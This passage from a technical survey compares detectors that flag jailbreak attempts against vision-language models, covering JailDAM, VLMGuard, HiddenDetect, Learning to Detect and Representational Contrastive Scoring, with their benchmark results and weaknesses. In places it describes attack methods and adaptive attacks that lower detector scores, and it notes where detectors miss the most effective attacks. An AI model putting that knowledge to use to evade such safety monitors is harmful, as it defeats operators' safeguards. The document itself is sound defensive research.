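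They applied both detectors to hidden states from a middle layer of LLaVA and to embeddings from FLAVA, a general encoder for text and images that needs no access to the protected model. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Input to the detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 95.5% | 91.3% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 96.4% | 95.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
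| Mahalanobis | LLaVA | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 88.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Mahalanobis | FLAVA | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

The comparison is slightly inexact because JailDAM's overall figure is identical to the original paper's, while its MM-SafetyBench figure comes from a new run and is 3.4 points lower than the original. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance, a formula from basic statistics, did better than JailDAM's memory and autoencoder. Access to LLaVA's hidden states cannot fully explain this, since the Mahalanobis distance also did better with FLAVA.

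The 99.4% score from such a simple method suggests that the test is easy. When Hua and colleagues plotted LLaVA's hidden states along their two main directions of variation, the MM-Vet inputs and the attacks formed clearly separate groups. All the benign test inputs came from MM-Vet, the same source as the training data, so a detector that had only learned to recognise MM-Vet could get a nearly perfect score without responding to harm.

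### Harmless inputs from an unfamiliar source

To test this, Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on part of MM-Vet, then tested it on the rest of MM-Vet and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. In a second test, they used the same trained detector and added two harmless datasets it had not seen: VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

| Measure | Familiar benign inputs only | With unfamiliar benign inputs |
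|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91.3% | 70.6% |
| Precision | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| Recall | 97.6% | 94.5% |

Some of the drop in precision comes from the larger number of benign inputs in the second test. But AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of attacks, also fell by more than 20 points. JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks but no longer reliably ranked them above harmless inputs.

The medical questions caused the problem because their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for MM-Vet and 0.158 for the attacks. The detector therefore scored harmless questions about scans as slightly more abnormal, on average, than attacks. The autoencoder had learned the patterns of everyday images, and an unfamiliar pattern raises its error whether or not the input is harmful. The first test hid this problem because its harmless inputs were familiar and its attacks were not.

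Unfamiliarity may not explain everything, since the Alpaca instructions were also new to the detector, yet their errors stayed low. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity. Medical scans may also be unusually hard because the harm categories in the JailDAM paper include health consultation. A scan could therefore match some of the unsafe concepts strongly and produce a pattern rare in MM-Vet. Testing the detector on unfamiliar images unrelated to the policy would separate the two explanations.

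Nian and colleagues partly answer this criticism in the original paper, arguing that updating the memory makes JailDAM more resilient when the inputs change. The retest may not have used updating. Its description covers the autoencoder but does not mention updating, and its starting AUROC of 91.3% is closer to the original figure without updating (90.4%) than to the one with it (94.7%). Updating might therefore have reduced the fall. However, it cannot distinguish a harmless new subject from a new attack, and the original paper presents the ability to "flag novel inputs as potential anomalies" as a strength.

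More varied benign training data would help with inputs from the sources it included, but users can always bring up new subjects. Hua and colleagues conclude that a detector also needs malicious examples. On their harder mixed benchmark, adding a second autoencoder trained on attacks raised JailDAM's AUROC from 78.9% to 91.5%.

### VLMGuard: finding attacks in unlabelled traffic

An operator with no labelled attacks may still have unlabelled ones among the inputs that users send. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed learning from these inputs in *VLMGuard*. They revised the paper in 2026 with newer models, and the results below come from that version.

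VLMGuard treats the traffic as a mixture in which a small share, π, is malicious. It first estimates which inputs belong to that share, then trains a classifier on the estimates. For the first step, it takes each input's last-token hidden state f at one layer of the protected model and subtracts the average μ over the whole mixture. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Each input receives the score

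κ = (1/k) × Σ λⱼ ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩²

where v₁ to vₖ are the k leading directions, λⱼ measures the variation along each, and the sum runs over all k. An input scores high if it lies far from the average along these directions. Fang and colleagues argue that attacks will do so because they are rare: benign inputs determine the average, and the attacks lie at a distance from it.

Inputs scoring above a threshold become the "malicious" training examples for a three-layer network, and the rest become the "benign" ones. The network is needed because wording, length and style also affect hidden states. When Fang and colleagues machine-translated benign text into another language and back, the text's κ scores rose and overlapped much more with those of attacks. The trained network separated the two groups better.

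### Whether rare attacks stand out

The paper's mathematics also shows how demanding this idea is. If Δ is the distance between the average benign and average malicious hidden states, their separation adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along the line joining them. In the main experiments the malicious share π is 0.5%, so this comes to about Δ²/200. Attacks are certain to shape the leading direction only if this added variance exceeds the variance within the groups, which requires Δ to be more than about 14 standard deviations. The method can work with a smaller gap because it uses several directions and attacks may vary more than benign inputs, but rarity alone does not ensure that attacks stand out.

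Fang and colleagues checked how well the first step found the attacks in one of their mixtures, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the protected model.

| Malicious share | Inputs in mixture | Inputs marked malicious | Marked inputs that were malicious | Malicious inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,281 | 20 | 25% | 83% |
| 1% | 1,288 | 31 | 35% | 85% |
| 5% | 1,342 | 113 | 55% | 93% |
| 10% | 1,417 | 213 | 63% | 95% |

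When malicious inputs made up 0.5% of the mixture, there were six of them. The first step found five and also marked 15 benign inputs as malicious. The classifier trained on these labels still reached an AUROC of 92.0%. With a single malicious input in the mixture, the AUROC was 88.2%.

A network can hardly learn what attacks have in common from one example, so most of the information probably came from elsewhere. A likely source is the 100 labelled inputs that Fang and colleagues used to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. In the two smaller of their three tests, this set is 8% to 10% as large as the unlabelled mixture, and it may well contain more attacks than the mixture does. VLMGuard therefore still needs a few labels. It came close to a detector trained on fully labelled data in two tests and beat it in the third. A comparison with a classifier trained on just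 those 100 inputs would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

Another result does not fit the explanation based on rarity. If 90% of the mixture is malicious, the attacks determine the average and the benign inputs should be the ones that stand out, which would reverse the labels. The reported AUROC at 90% was still 95.8%. Attacks may simply vary more along the leading directions, whatever their share. (It is also unclear how the researchers built that mixture. They say that they kept every benign input, but their training data contain too few malicious ones to reach 90% that way.)

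Attacks could make up far less than 0.5% of traffic in deployment, and detection gets harder as benign traffic increases. With the number of malicious inputs held constant, AUROC fell from 97.8% with 100 benign inputs to 92.0% with 1,275. Fang and colleagues suggest periodically removing benign inputs from the collected traffic.

### VLMGuard's accuracy and its tests on unusual inputs

Across the three tests, VLMGuard averaged an AUROC of 93.0% on LLaVA and 94.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.4, prompted to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, averaged 89.4%. Using the image helped VLMGuard a good deal. On one test, the full version scored 92.0%, compared with 79.7% for a version built on a text-only model. The classifier adds 0.25 milliseconds to a forward pass of the protected model.

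As in other mixed test sets, the malicious class covers more than jailbreak attempts. Here it includes requests for medical and financial advice.

Unlike many papers in this field, the revised paper also reports detection at low false positive rates. In a test where AUROC was 94.4%, VLMGuard caught 74.5% of malicious inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 33.3% at 0.1%. To catch 95%, it had to flag 10.8% of benign inputs. An operator with mostly benign traffic would have to choose between missing at least a quarter of attacks and accepting many false alarms.

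One of the tests run by Fang and colleagues has the same weakness as JailDAM's protocol, because all the benign inputs come from one dataset and all the malicious ones from another. They therefore also tested on VLGuard, a dataset that contains both kinds, and AUROC was still 91.1%. This is better evidence that the classifier responds to something other than the source of an input.

VLMGuard also tests its classifier on unusual but harmless inputs, exam questions with images from the MMMU benchmark. By the paper's measure, these differed more from the ordinary benign inputs than the attacks did, yet the classifier gave them low scores. But the unlabelled training mixture already included 200 MMMU questions, and the test used another 200. The result therefore shows that VLMGuard can handle an unusual subject once it is common in the collected traffic. VLMGuard has no result equivalent to JailDAM's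 retest, which used subjects absent from training.

Three more experiments tested attackers who adapt to the detector. In the first, the attacker could see VLMGuard's scores, generated 20 paraphrases of each malicious request and kept the five that scored lowest. The kept paraphrases scored 0.89 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.64 for HiddenDetect, another detector based on hidden states. This comparison is of little use because the two detectors may not use the same scale or threshold.

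In the second experiment, the attacker moved the request from the text into a typographic image. AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 92.0% for the original attacks. The benign inputs did not undergo the same change, so the presence of a picture of text may have helped the classifier.

The third attacker had white-box access and optimised the image over 20 steps to lower the detector's score, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. VLMGuard's AUROC fell to 82.4%, while HiddenDetect's fell to 48.9%, about chance. Fang and colleagues do not report how many of the altered inputs passed VLMGuard at its working threshold, or whether those inputs still got a forbidden answer from the protected model, so the attack success rate is unknown.

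## NEARSIDE, HiddenDetect and Learning to Detect: directions in the model's activations

VLMGuard has to estimate which inputs in its traffic are malicious before it can train a classifier. An operator who already has labelled examples can skip this estimate and subtract the average hidden state of the harmless inputs from the average hidden state of the attacks. The result is a direction, a vector pointing from the harmless inputs towards the attacks. If the two groups differ mainly along this direction, the detector only has to measure how far along it a new input lies.

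Zhang and colleagues used a direction of this kind to push models towards refusing, but detectors can also measure a model's activations along it. Detectors that do this differ mainly in where they get the direction. NEARSIDE derives it from pairs of clean and perturbed inputs, HiddenDetect from a list of words, and Learning to Detect from trained classifiers.

### Projecting a hidden state onto a direction

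Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, that harmless inputs averaged (1, 2), and that attacks averaged (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector w = (0.6, 0.8). The score of a hidden state h is its projection onto w:

h · w = 0.6 × (first number) + 0.8 × (second number)

| Input | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
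| Average harmless input | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Average attack | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Input A | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Input A after a shift | (1, 4) | 3.8 |
| Input B | (6, 1) | 4.4 |

A threshold halfway between the two averages is 4.7, so the detector flags input A. The next row shows that adding an image can shift input A towards the harmless side, to (1, 4), so that the detector no longer flags it. Zhang and colleagues measured a shift like this.

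Input B is about five units from both averages, so it resembles neither group. It also passes, because most of that distance is at right angles to w and does not affect the projection. A detector that measures unusualness in every direction, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, might flag it. But ignoring those directions can also prevent false alarms. An unfamiliar harmless subject, the kind of input that caused JailDAM's false alarms, does not raise the score if it moves the hidden state only at right angles to w.

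The difference between averages is not always the direction that best separates the groups. If harmless inputs vary widely along it, the groups overlap, and a trained linear classifier may find a better direction. Some detectors also replace the projection with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of h, so doubling both numbers in h doubles the projection but leaves the cosine similarity unchanged.

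### NEARSIDE: one vector from pairs of inputs

In 2024, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to perturbed images. Their detector, NEARSIDE, starts from pairs that consist of a clean input and a perturbed version of it. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states in each pair:

v = (1/n) × Σ (h_perturbed − h_clean)

Averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's. Pairing helps because both groups then contain the same pictures and questions, so their subject matter cancels out and the difference mostly reflects the effect of the perturbation. Once an operator has v, checking an input takes a single projection on top of the model's forward pass.

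However, NEARSIDE's vector describes how a perturbation changes the hidden state, not whether a request is harmful. A typographic image needs no perturbation, so there is little reason to expect it to score high. NEARSIDE also needs labelled attacks made for a particular model, and Huang and colleagues worked with the open models of the time, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Most later detectors are designed to pick up a signal that different kinds of attack might share.

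### HiddenDetect: a direction made of words

One such signal may be the model's tendency to refuse. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency without any training, so its detector is a useful baseline for learned ones.

They rely on the way a language model chooses its next word. The model multiplies its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying hidden states from earlier layers by W gives a rough idea of which words the model would predict at that point in its computation.

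Jiang and colleagues collected a model's replies to harmful requests with images and made a list of the most frequent refusal words. They then applied W to the last-token hidden state at every layer, took the five highest-scoring tokens, and added any related to refusal to the list. They repeated this until few new tokens appeared. The published list has 20 tokens. Some express refusal or regret ("sorry", "unfortunately"), but many describe danger or crime ("deadly", "illegal"), so the detector may react partly to alarming subjects.

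The refusal vector r has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for all others. The strength of the refusal signal at layer l is

Fₗ = cos(W hₗ, r)

With 20 ones in r, this equals the sum of the 20 token scores divided by the product of √20 and the Euclidean length of the full list of scores. The numerator is a projection of the hidden state onto the sum of the 20 tokens' W vectors. The refusal vector therefore also defines a direction in hidden-state space, although the researchers specified it in words.

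To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model and subtracted the average safe F from the average unsafe F at each layer. They kept the range between the first and last layers where this gap was larger than in the final layer. For LLaVA, the range was layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of F across this range, so the score is higher when the refusal signal is strong or lasts over many layers.

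HiddenDetect trains no weights, but it does use labelled examples. Some of the six unsafe prompts have the same format as attacks in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, two of its test sets. With so few examples, this overlap can only have influenced the choice of layers, but it means the test attacks were not entirely new.

### How well the refusal signal works

Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of text inputs, XSTest and FigTxt, and two sets with images, FigImg and MM-SafetyBench. FigTxt contains harmful requests from FigStep as text, along with 300 safe questions, half of them written in the same step-by-step format. FigImg contains FigStep's typographic images. The benign inputs for both image sets come from MM-Vet. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows the average for GradSafe, a gradient-based detector.

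| Protected model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 86.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 79.8% |
| CogVLM | 83.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 76.2% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 72.1% |

On all three models, AUROC was 10 to 14 points lower for FigStep's images than for its text. A detector that only recognised pictures of text would have easily separated those images from MM-Vet, which is mostly ordinary images. The lower score suggests that HiddenDetect measures refusal, and that refusal is weaker when the request is an image, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

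Detection depended heavily on the choice of layers. In a separate comparison, AUROC on FigImg was 83.0% with the selected layers, 64.0% with all layers, and 50.2%, about chance, without the selected layers. Jiang and colleagues also gave LLaVA harmless questions that contained alarming words. Multiplying the weights in layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 raised the number of refusals from 33 to 47. These layers therefore seem to contribute to refusal rather than just correlate with it, although Jiang and colleagues did not scale any layers outside that range for comparison.

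A refusal signal can reveal a successful jailbreak because it can appear in the model's middle layers even when the model goes on to answer the request. Jiang and colleagues find that the gap in this signal between safe and unsafe inputs is widest in those layers and narrows towards the end. In the final layer, many malicious inputs have a weaker refusal signal than benign ones.

The same analysis points to the method's main weakness. Jailbreak attempts produced a weaker signal than direct requests across the layers, and the signal peaked later, especially with generated images. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. HiddenDetect should therefore be worst at detecting the attacks that work best, and a test set with many failed attacks would overstate its performance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may not produce a distinct pattern at all.

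### Learning to Detect: trained directions and an autoencoder

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word list with directions learned from data. The training set contains safe inputs and openly harmful ones but no jailbreak attempts, so none of the attacks used in testing appear in training.

At each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate the safe inputs from the harmful ones using the last-token hidden state. Its output is

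sₗ = σ(wₗ · hₗ + bₗ)

Here wₗ is the learned direction, bₗ shifts the boundary, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues call the learned directions safety concept activation vectors. They keep only the layers that pass a validation accuracy cut-off of 0.9. The outputs from these layers form a short list s with one number per layer.

This list goes into an autoencoder trained only on safe inputs, and the detector's score is the reconstruction error, as in JailDAM. If a jailbreak attempt looks harmless in some layers and harmful in others, any single layer may be too ambiguous to classify it, but the combination across layers can still be one that safe inputs never produce.

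JailDAM's autoencoder misclassified medical scans as attacks. Here, the linear classifiers are meant to remove most of the subject matter first. A question about an unfamiliar topic may look unusual in many ways and still look safe at every layer.

Liang and colleagues tested five attacks on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. MML disguises the request so that the model must reconstruct it from the text and image together, and JOOD transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms. HADES combines constructed images with perturbations. VAJM optimises the pixels of an image, and UMK optimises both an image and accompanying text. In both VAJM and UMK, the attacker uses the gradients of a multimodal model but does not account for the detector.

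The 400 safe inputs came from SEED-Bench in the main test and from MM-Vet v2 in a second test. The table shows AUROC on LLaVA. GradSafe-Adapt is a version of GradSafe fitted to labelled conversations.

| Attack | Learning to Detect, SEED-Bench | GradSafe-Adapt, SEED-Bench | Learning to Detect, MM-Vet v2 | HiddenDetect, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 100.00% | 100.00% | 97.06% | 32.53% |
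| JOOD | 99.97% | 85.84% | 96.36% | 90.90% |
| HADES | 100.00% | 96.90% | 99.89% | 98.99% |
| VAJM | 100.00% | 76.80% | 99.58% | 97.00% |
| UMK | 100.00% | 5.63% | 97.03% | 83.83% |

### What an AUROC far below one half means

GradSafe-Adapt's AUROC on UMK was 5.63%, far below the roughly 50% expected from a detector with no information. The detector separated attacks from safe inputs well but ranked them the wrong way round, so a randomly chosen safe input would score higher than a randomly chosen attack about 94% of the time.

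Reversing the scores would raise AUROC on UMK to 94.37% but lower it on MML from 100% to 0%, since the detector already ranks MML correctly. An operator would have to know which attack to expect before choosing whether to reverse the scores. The problem is also specific to one model, because GradSafe-Adapt's AUROC on UMK was above 96% on both Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. The optimisation behind UMK may push the model so far towards compliance that the detector scores the attack as safer than real safe inputs.

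HiddenDetect's 32.53% on MML is a milder case. If LLaVA does not recognise the disguised request as harmful, there is no refusal signal to measure, and an ordinary question may happen to score higher on the listed words than the request does.

Liang and colleagues found another reversal when they gave Learning to Detect's autoencoder raw hidden states instead of the classifiers' outputs. Average AUROC fell to between 15.1% and 48.3%, depending on the model. The autoencoder was rebuilding attacks more accurately than safe inputs, possibly because attacks made by a single method resemble one another while safe inputs vary widely. Inputs that are unusual to the autoencoder can therefore be more likely to be safe than harmful. The learned directions account for much of the method's success. Replacing the learned features with HiddenDetect's gave an average AUROC of 62.9% to 81.3%. Keeping the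 classifiers but replacing the autoencoder with a simple rule, which flagged an input if any layer's output was too high, gave 71.0% to 87.9%.

### How much depends on the safe inputs

The lowest figure for LLaVA in the main test is 99.97%, because nearly every safe input had a lower reconstruction error than nearly every attack. The average error was 0.0095 on SEED-Bench, compared with 0.48 to 0.90 for the five attacks.

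On MM-Vet v2, the average error was 0.107, about eleven times higher. With the same attacks and detector, the lowest AUROC fell to 96.36% on LLaVA and 89.12% on CogVLM. These are still good results, and the drop is far smaller than JailDAM's. But Liang and colleagues set LLaVA's threshold at 0.075, based on about 200 safe questions from another dataset, MOAT. At that threshold, the detector caught every attack and flagged about 10 of the 400 SEED-Bench inputs, judging by the reported F1 of 0.988. The average error on MM-Vet v2 is above this threshold, so an operator who kept it should expect many more false alarms.

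The method appears in two preprints, which are versions of the same work and not independent tests. The second has lower figures because it uses MM-Vet v2 as its main source of safe inputs and adds a sixth attack. Its average AUROC on LLaVA is 98.2%, but the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is only 48.7%. For the MML attack, that true positive rate is zero, although AUROC is 96.5%. With SEED-Bench as the safe inputs and five attacks, the true positive rate at the same false positive rate was 99.9%.

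The second preprint also partly addresses the problem with unfamiliar subjects, showing that the detector does not treat all of them as attacks. On LLaVA, harmless exam questions from MMMU had average errors of 0.03 for art, 0.10 for computer science and 0.11 for mathematics, far below the averages for attacks. The computer science and mathematics averages are still above 0.075, however, so the threshold would need adjusting for users who ask such questions.

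The linear classifiers took 12 seconds to train and the autoencoder took two. Checking an input took 0.25 seconds on LLaVA, compared with 0.67 for HiddenDetect, which has to multiply hidden states by the large unembedding matrix. Liang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test an attacker who tries to manipulate the hidden states the detector relies on.

### Why retests of HiddenDetect disagree

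HiddenDetect has become a common baseline, so several groups have tested it on their own choice of models and attacks. Their results range from close agreement with the original paper to near-complete failure.

| Test | Protected model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC 92.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen-VL-Chat | AUROC 82.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | LLaVA | AUROC 90.1% |
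| Hua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | AUROC 79.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, MM-Vet v2 | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC 80.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, MM-Vet v2 | Qwen2.5-VL | AUROC 81.6% |
| Azov and colleagues, image attacks | – | F1 0.11 |

Hua and colleagues' figures are only two or three points below the originals, and the way they combined the data could explain a gap of that size. Jiang and colleagues averaged four separate AUROCs, each comparing attacks with a matching set of benign inputs, text with text and images with images. Hua and colleagues pooled everything into one test, which also compares inputs with images to inputs without them. Because the image itself shifts the hidden state, a harmless question with an image can score higher than a harmful one without.

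Liang and colleagues report a lower figure on LLaVA mostly because of the attacks they tested. HiddenDetect averages 80.7% over all five attacks and 92.7% without MML, which is almost exactly the original result. Jiang and colleagues did not test any attack that hides the request as MML does.

The change of model probably matters for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model, so later researchers had to adapt the detector to Qwen2.5-VL. Liang and colleagues kept the default word list and used only layer 24, compared with 14 layers on LLaVA. Some entries on the list, such as "crim" and "shouldn", are fragments that depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens, so a list compiled for one model's vocabulary may fit another's poorly.

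None of these differences is large enough to explain an F1 of 0.11, but the threshold could, because it affects F1 and not AUROC. A detector with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.11 if it caught about 6% of attacks. Catching so few would not be surprising if Azov and colleagues held HiddenDetect to their own limit of 0.1% false positives. In Liang and colleagues' main test, HiddenDetect caught on average only 8.7% of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL at a false positive rate of 1%, even though its AUROC on that model was around 80%. With equal numbers of attacks and safe inputs, those rates give an F1 of about 0.16.

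A threshold chosen on one set of safe inputs can also fail on another. With thresholds based on MOAT, HiddenDetect's F1 was 0.12 against UMK on Qwen2.5-VL and zero against MML on all three models. Azov and colleagues also count prompt injections as attacks, which may add to the gap because these may give the model nothing to refuse.

The white-box test by Fang and colleagues is not comparable with these retests, in which the attacks took no account of HiddenDetect.

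## Representational Contrastive Scoring: comparing an input with known benign and known malicious examples

JailDAM learned only from benign inputs and mistook harmless questions about medical scans for attacks. Hua and colleagues therefore gave their detector both benign and malicious examples. Their method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), scores an input by its distance from known benign inputs minus its distance from known malicious ones. An unfamiliar harmless input can be far from both groups, so it won't necessarily get a high score.

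RCS has two versions, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and the other on nearest neighbours. Both start by choosing a layer of the protected model, taking the last-token hidden state at that layer and compressing it with a small trained network.

### Choosing a layer from pairs of prompts

Hua and colleagues look for the layers of LLaVA where harmful and harmless prompts lie furthest apart, because building and testing a detector on each of its 32 layers would take hours or days. They use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have nearly the same wording, but only one is harmful. Subject and style barely differ within a pair, so a gap between the harmful and harmless prompts should mostly reflect harm.

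They calculate three numbers for each layer:

- The margin is the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the groups.
- The silhouette score compares a prompt's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b. It equals (b − a) / max(a, b), so it approaches 1 when the groups are compact and well separated.
- The discriminative ratio is the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical distance between prompts in the same group.

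The method rescales the three numbers and averages them into one score per layer. On LLaVA, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest, and the whole calculation took less than five minutes on one GPU.

Across LLaVA's layers, the correlation between this score and the detectors' performance was above 0.8. This is a lenient test, because the earliest layers probably have both low scores and poor detection performance, which would raise the correlation even if the score could not rank the middle layers. However, the exact choice of layer seems to matter little. With four other sets of prompts, some of them unpaired, the top three layers always fell between 16 and 20, and layer 17 gave a slightly higher AUROC than layer 16. The layer chosen with SGXSTest, which contains only text, also worked for inputs with images.

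### Compressing the hidden state

At layer 16, the nearest-neighbour version reached an AUROC of 97.7% using the last token's hidden state. Averaging over the last five tokens lowered this to 90.8%, and averaging over all tokens lowered it to 72.7%.

The training set has only 2,000 inputs, too few to estimate how a hidden state's 4,096 dimensions vary together. A three-layer network therefore maps each hidden state to a vector z of 256 numbers. Its training minimises two losses. The first concerns datasets:

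L_dataset = Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ (same dataset) + Σ max(0, m_d − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖) (different datasets)

This pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes inputs from different datasets apart until the distance between them reaches m_d. The second loss concerns safety:

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖)

The safety loss pushes the average benign vector and the average malicious vector apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m_s. In the main experiments, this loss has five times the weight of the dataset loss.

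The dataset loss does not use safety labels, and the safety loss uses only the two averages. Every training dataset is entirely benign or entirely malicious. The network could therefore reduce both losses by identifying which dataset an input came from, so testing on other sources is important.

On LLaVA, the network improved detection modestly, raising AUROC from 96.1% to 97.7% for the nearest-neighbour version and from 95.0% to 98.6% for the Mahalanobis version. On InternVL3, it raised AUROC from 84.6% to 93.0% for the nearest-neighbour version and from 81.0% to 95.0% for the Mahalanobis version.

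Both losses are necessary. On LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version's AUROC fell to 89.2% with only the safety loss and to 88.0% with only the dataset loss. Raw hidden states gave 96.1%, so using a network trained with only one of the losses was worse than using no network.

### The two scores, with an example in one dimension

The Mahalanobis version describes each training dataset by its average μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its score is

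s(z) = min D(z, μ, Σ) over benign datasets − min D(z, μ, Σ) over malicious datasets

where D is the Mahalanobis distance. The detector thus compares the closest benign dataset with the closest malicious one. Some datasets have only a few hundred examples, so Hua and colleagues stabilise each covariance estimate by blending it with a simpler one in which every direction varies equally.

The nearest-neighbour version makes no assumption about the shape of the groups. It scales every vector to length 1 and calculates

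s(z) = ‖z − b₍₅₀₎‖ − ‖z − m₍₅₀₎‖

where b₍₅₀₎ is the 50th nearest benign training example and m₍₅₀₎ the 50th nearest malicious one. Using the 50th neighbour prevents a few odd examples from deciding the score. In both versions, a higher score means that the input lies relatively closer to the attacks.

Suppose z is a single number, the benign examples lie at −1, 0 and 1, and the malicious ones lie at 8, 10 and 12. The benign group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the malicious group has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The table uses the second nearest neighbour instead of the 50th and leaves out the scaling to length 1.

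| Input | z | Distance to benign group | Distance to malicious group | Mahalanobis score | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | −8 |
| Unfamiliar harmless question | −6 | 6 | 8 | −2 | −10 |
| Attack | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Very unfamiliar harmless question | −20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | −10 |

The inputs at −6 and 6 are equally far from the benign group, so a detector trained only on benign inputs would have to flag both or neither. With a threshold of 0, both versions of RCS flag the attack and pass the harmless question.

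The last row shows that malicious examples do not entirely remove the problem. The Mahalanobis version flags the input at −20, even though it lies on the opposite side of the benign group from every attack. The input is 30 units from the malicious mean and 20 from the benign mean, but the malicious group is more spread out, so these distances are 15 and 20 standard deviations respectively. A Mahalanobis detector can therefore still mistake very unusual harmless inputs for attacks when its malicious datasets vary more than its benign ones.

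### Why the score approximates a likelihood ratio

Subtracting the distances has a basis in statistics. The likelihood ratio of an input is

Λ(z) = p(z | malicious) / p(z | benign)

The likelihood ratio Λ(z) measures how much more common inputs like z are among attacks than among benign inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector achieves the highest true positive rate for a given false positive rate by flagging inputs whose Λ is above a suitable threshold. A detector trained only on benign inputs can estimate only the denominator, which measures how common such inputs are among benign ones, so it cannot distinguish an input that is rare everywhere from one that is rare among benign inputs but common among attacks.

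If each group follows a normal distribution in one dimension, then

log Λ = ½ (D_benign² − D_malicious²) + log(σ_benign / σ_malicious)

where σ is a group's standard deviation. In the example, this is about 15 for the attack at 6 and about −15 for the harmless question at −6. It is about 87 for the question at −20, so the false alarm there comes from assuming normal distributions and would occur even with the exact ratio.

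The Mahalanobis score can rank inputs in a different order from the true log-likelihood ratio, because the score leaves out the squares and the last term. Hua and colleagues describe the score as "monotonically related" to the ratio, which would mean that the order is always the same. An input at distances of 2 and 1 has a score of 1, and half the difference of its squared distances is 1.5. An input at distances of 10 and 9.2 has a lower score, 0.8, but half the difference of its squared distances is higher, 7.7. The nearest-neighbour score is also an approximation, as it treats a short distance to the 50th neighbour as a sign that such inputs are common.

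The lemma also assumes access to the true distributions. RCS estimates them from 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious examples, and no sample of past attacks can represent attacks that people invent later.

### A mixed benchmark

Hua and colleagues built a harder test than JailDAM's. When they plotted LLaVA's hidden states for a wide mix of datasets, benign and malicious inputs overlapped far more than in JailDAM's test. Even ordinary text instructions from Alpaca overlapped with harmful ones from AdvBench.

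| | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Training, text | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282) | AdvBench (300), DAN (150) |
| Training, with images | MM-Vet (218) | JailbreakV-28K, two attack types (550) |
| Test, text | XSTest (250), FigTxt (300) | XSTest (200), FigTxt (350) |
| Test, with images | VizWiz (450) | Perturbed images (200), JailbreakV-28K's FigStep type (150) |

VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. JailbreakV-28K is the only source used in both training and testing, and the attack types differ between the two.

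The text half of the test is well designed. XSTest and FigTxt each supply both benign and malicious inputs, so a detector cannot do well just by recognising the source. The half with images offers less protection against this shortcut, because each of its sources is entirely benign or entirely malicious.

The malicious text inputs also make up 550 of the 900 malicious test inputs, and they are mostly direct requests with nothing added to get past a refusal. The held-out FigStep type accounts for only 150. The Mahalanobis version of RCS had an overall true positive rate of 97.2%, so it missed about 25 malicious inputs. Even if all 25 were of the FigStep type, it would have caught about 83% of that type.

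### Results over 20 runs

The RCS results in the table are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. Each RCS row is for one of the three layers that the selection method ranked highest.

| Detector | Model or encoder | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, Mahalanobis | LLaVA, layer 16 | 91.0% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.6% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | LLaVA, layer 16 | 92.0% | 94.1% | 10.1% | 97.7% |
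| RCS, Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 87.0% | 98.2% | 24.2% | 98.1% |
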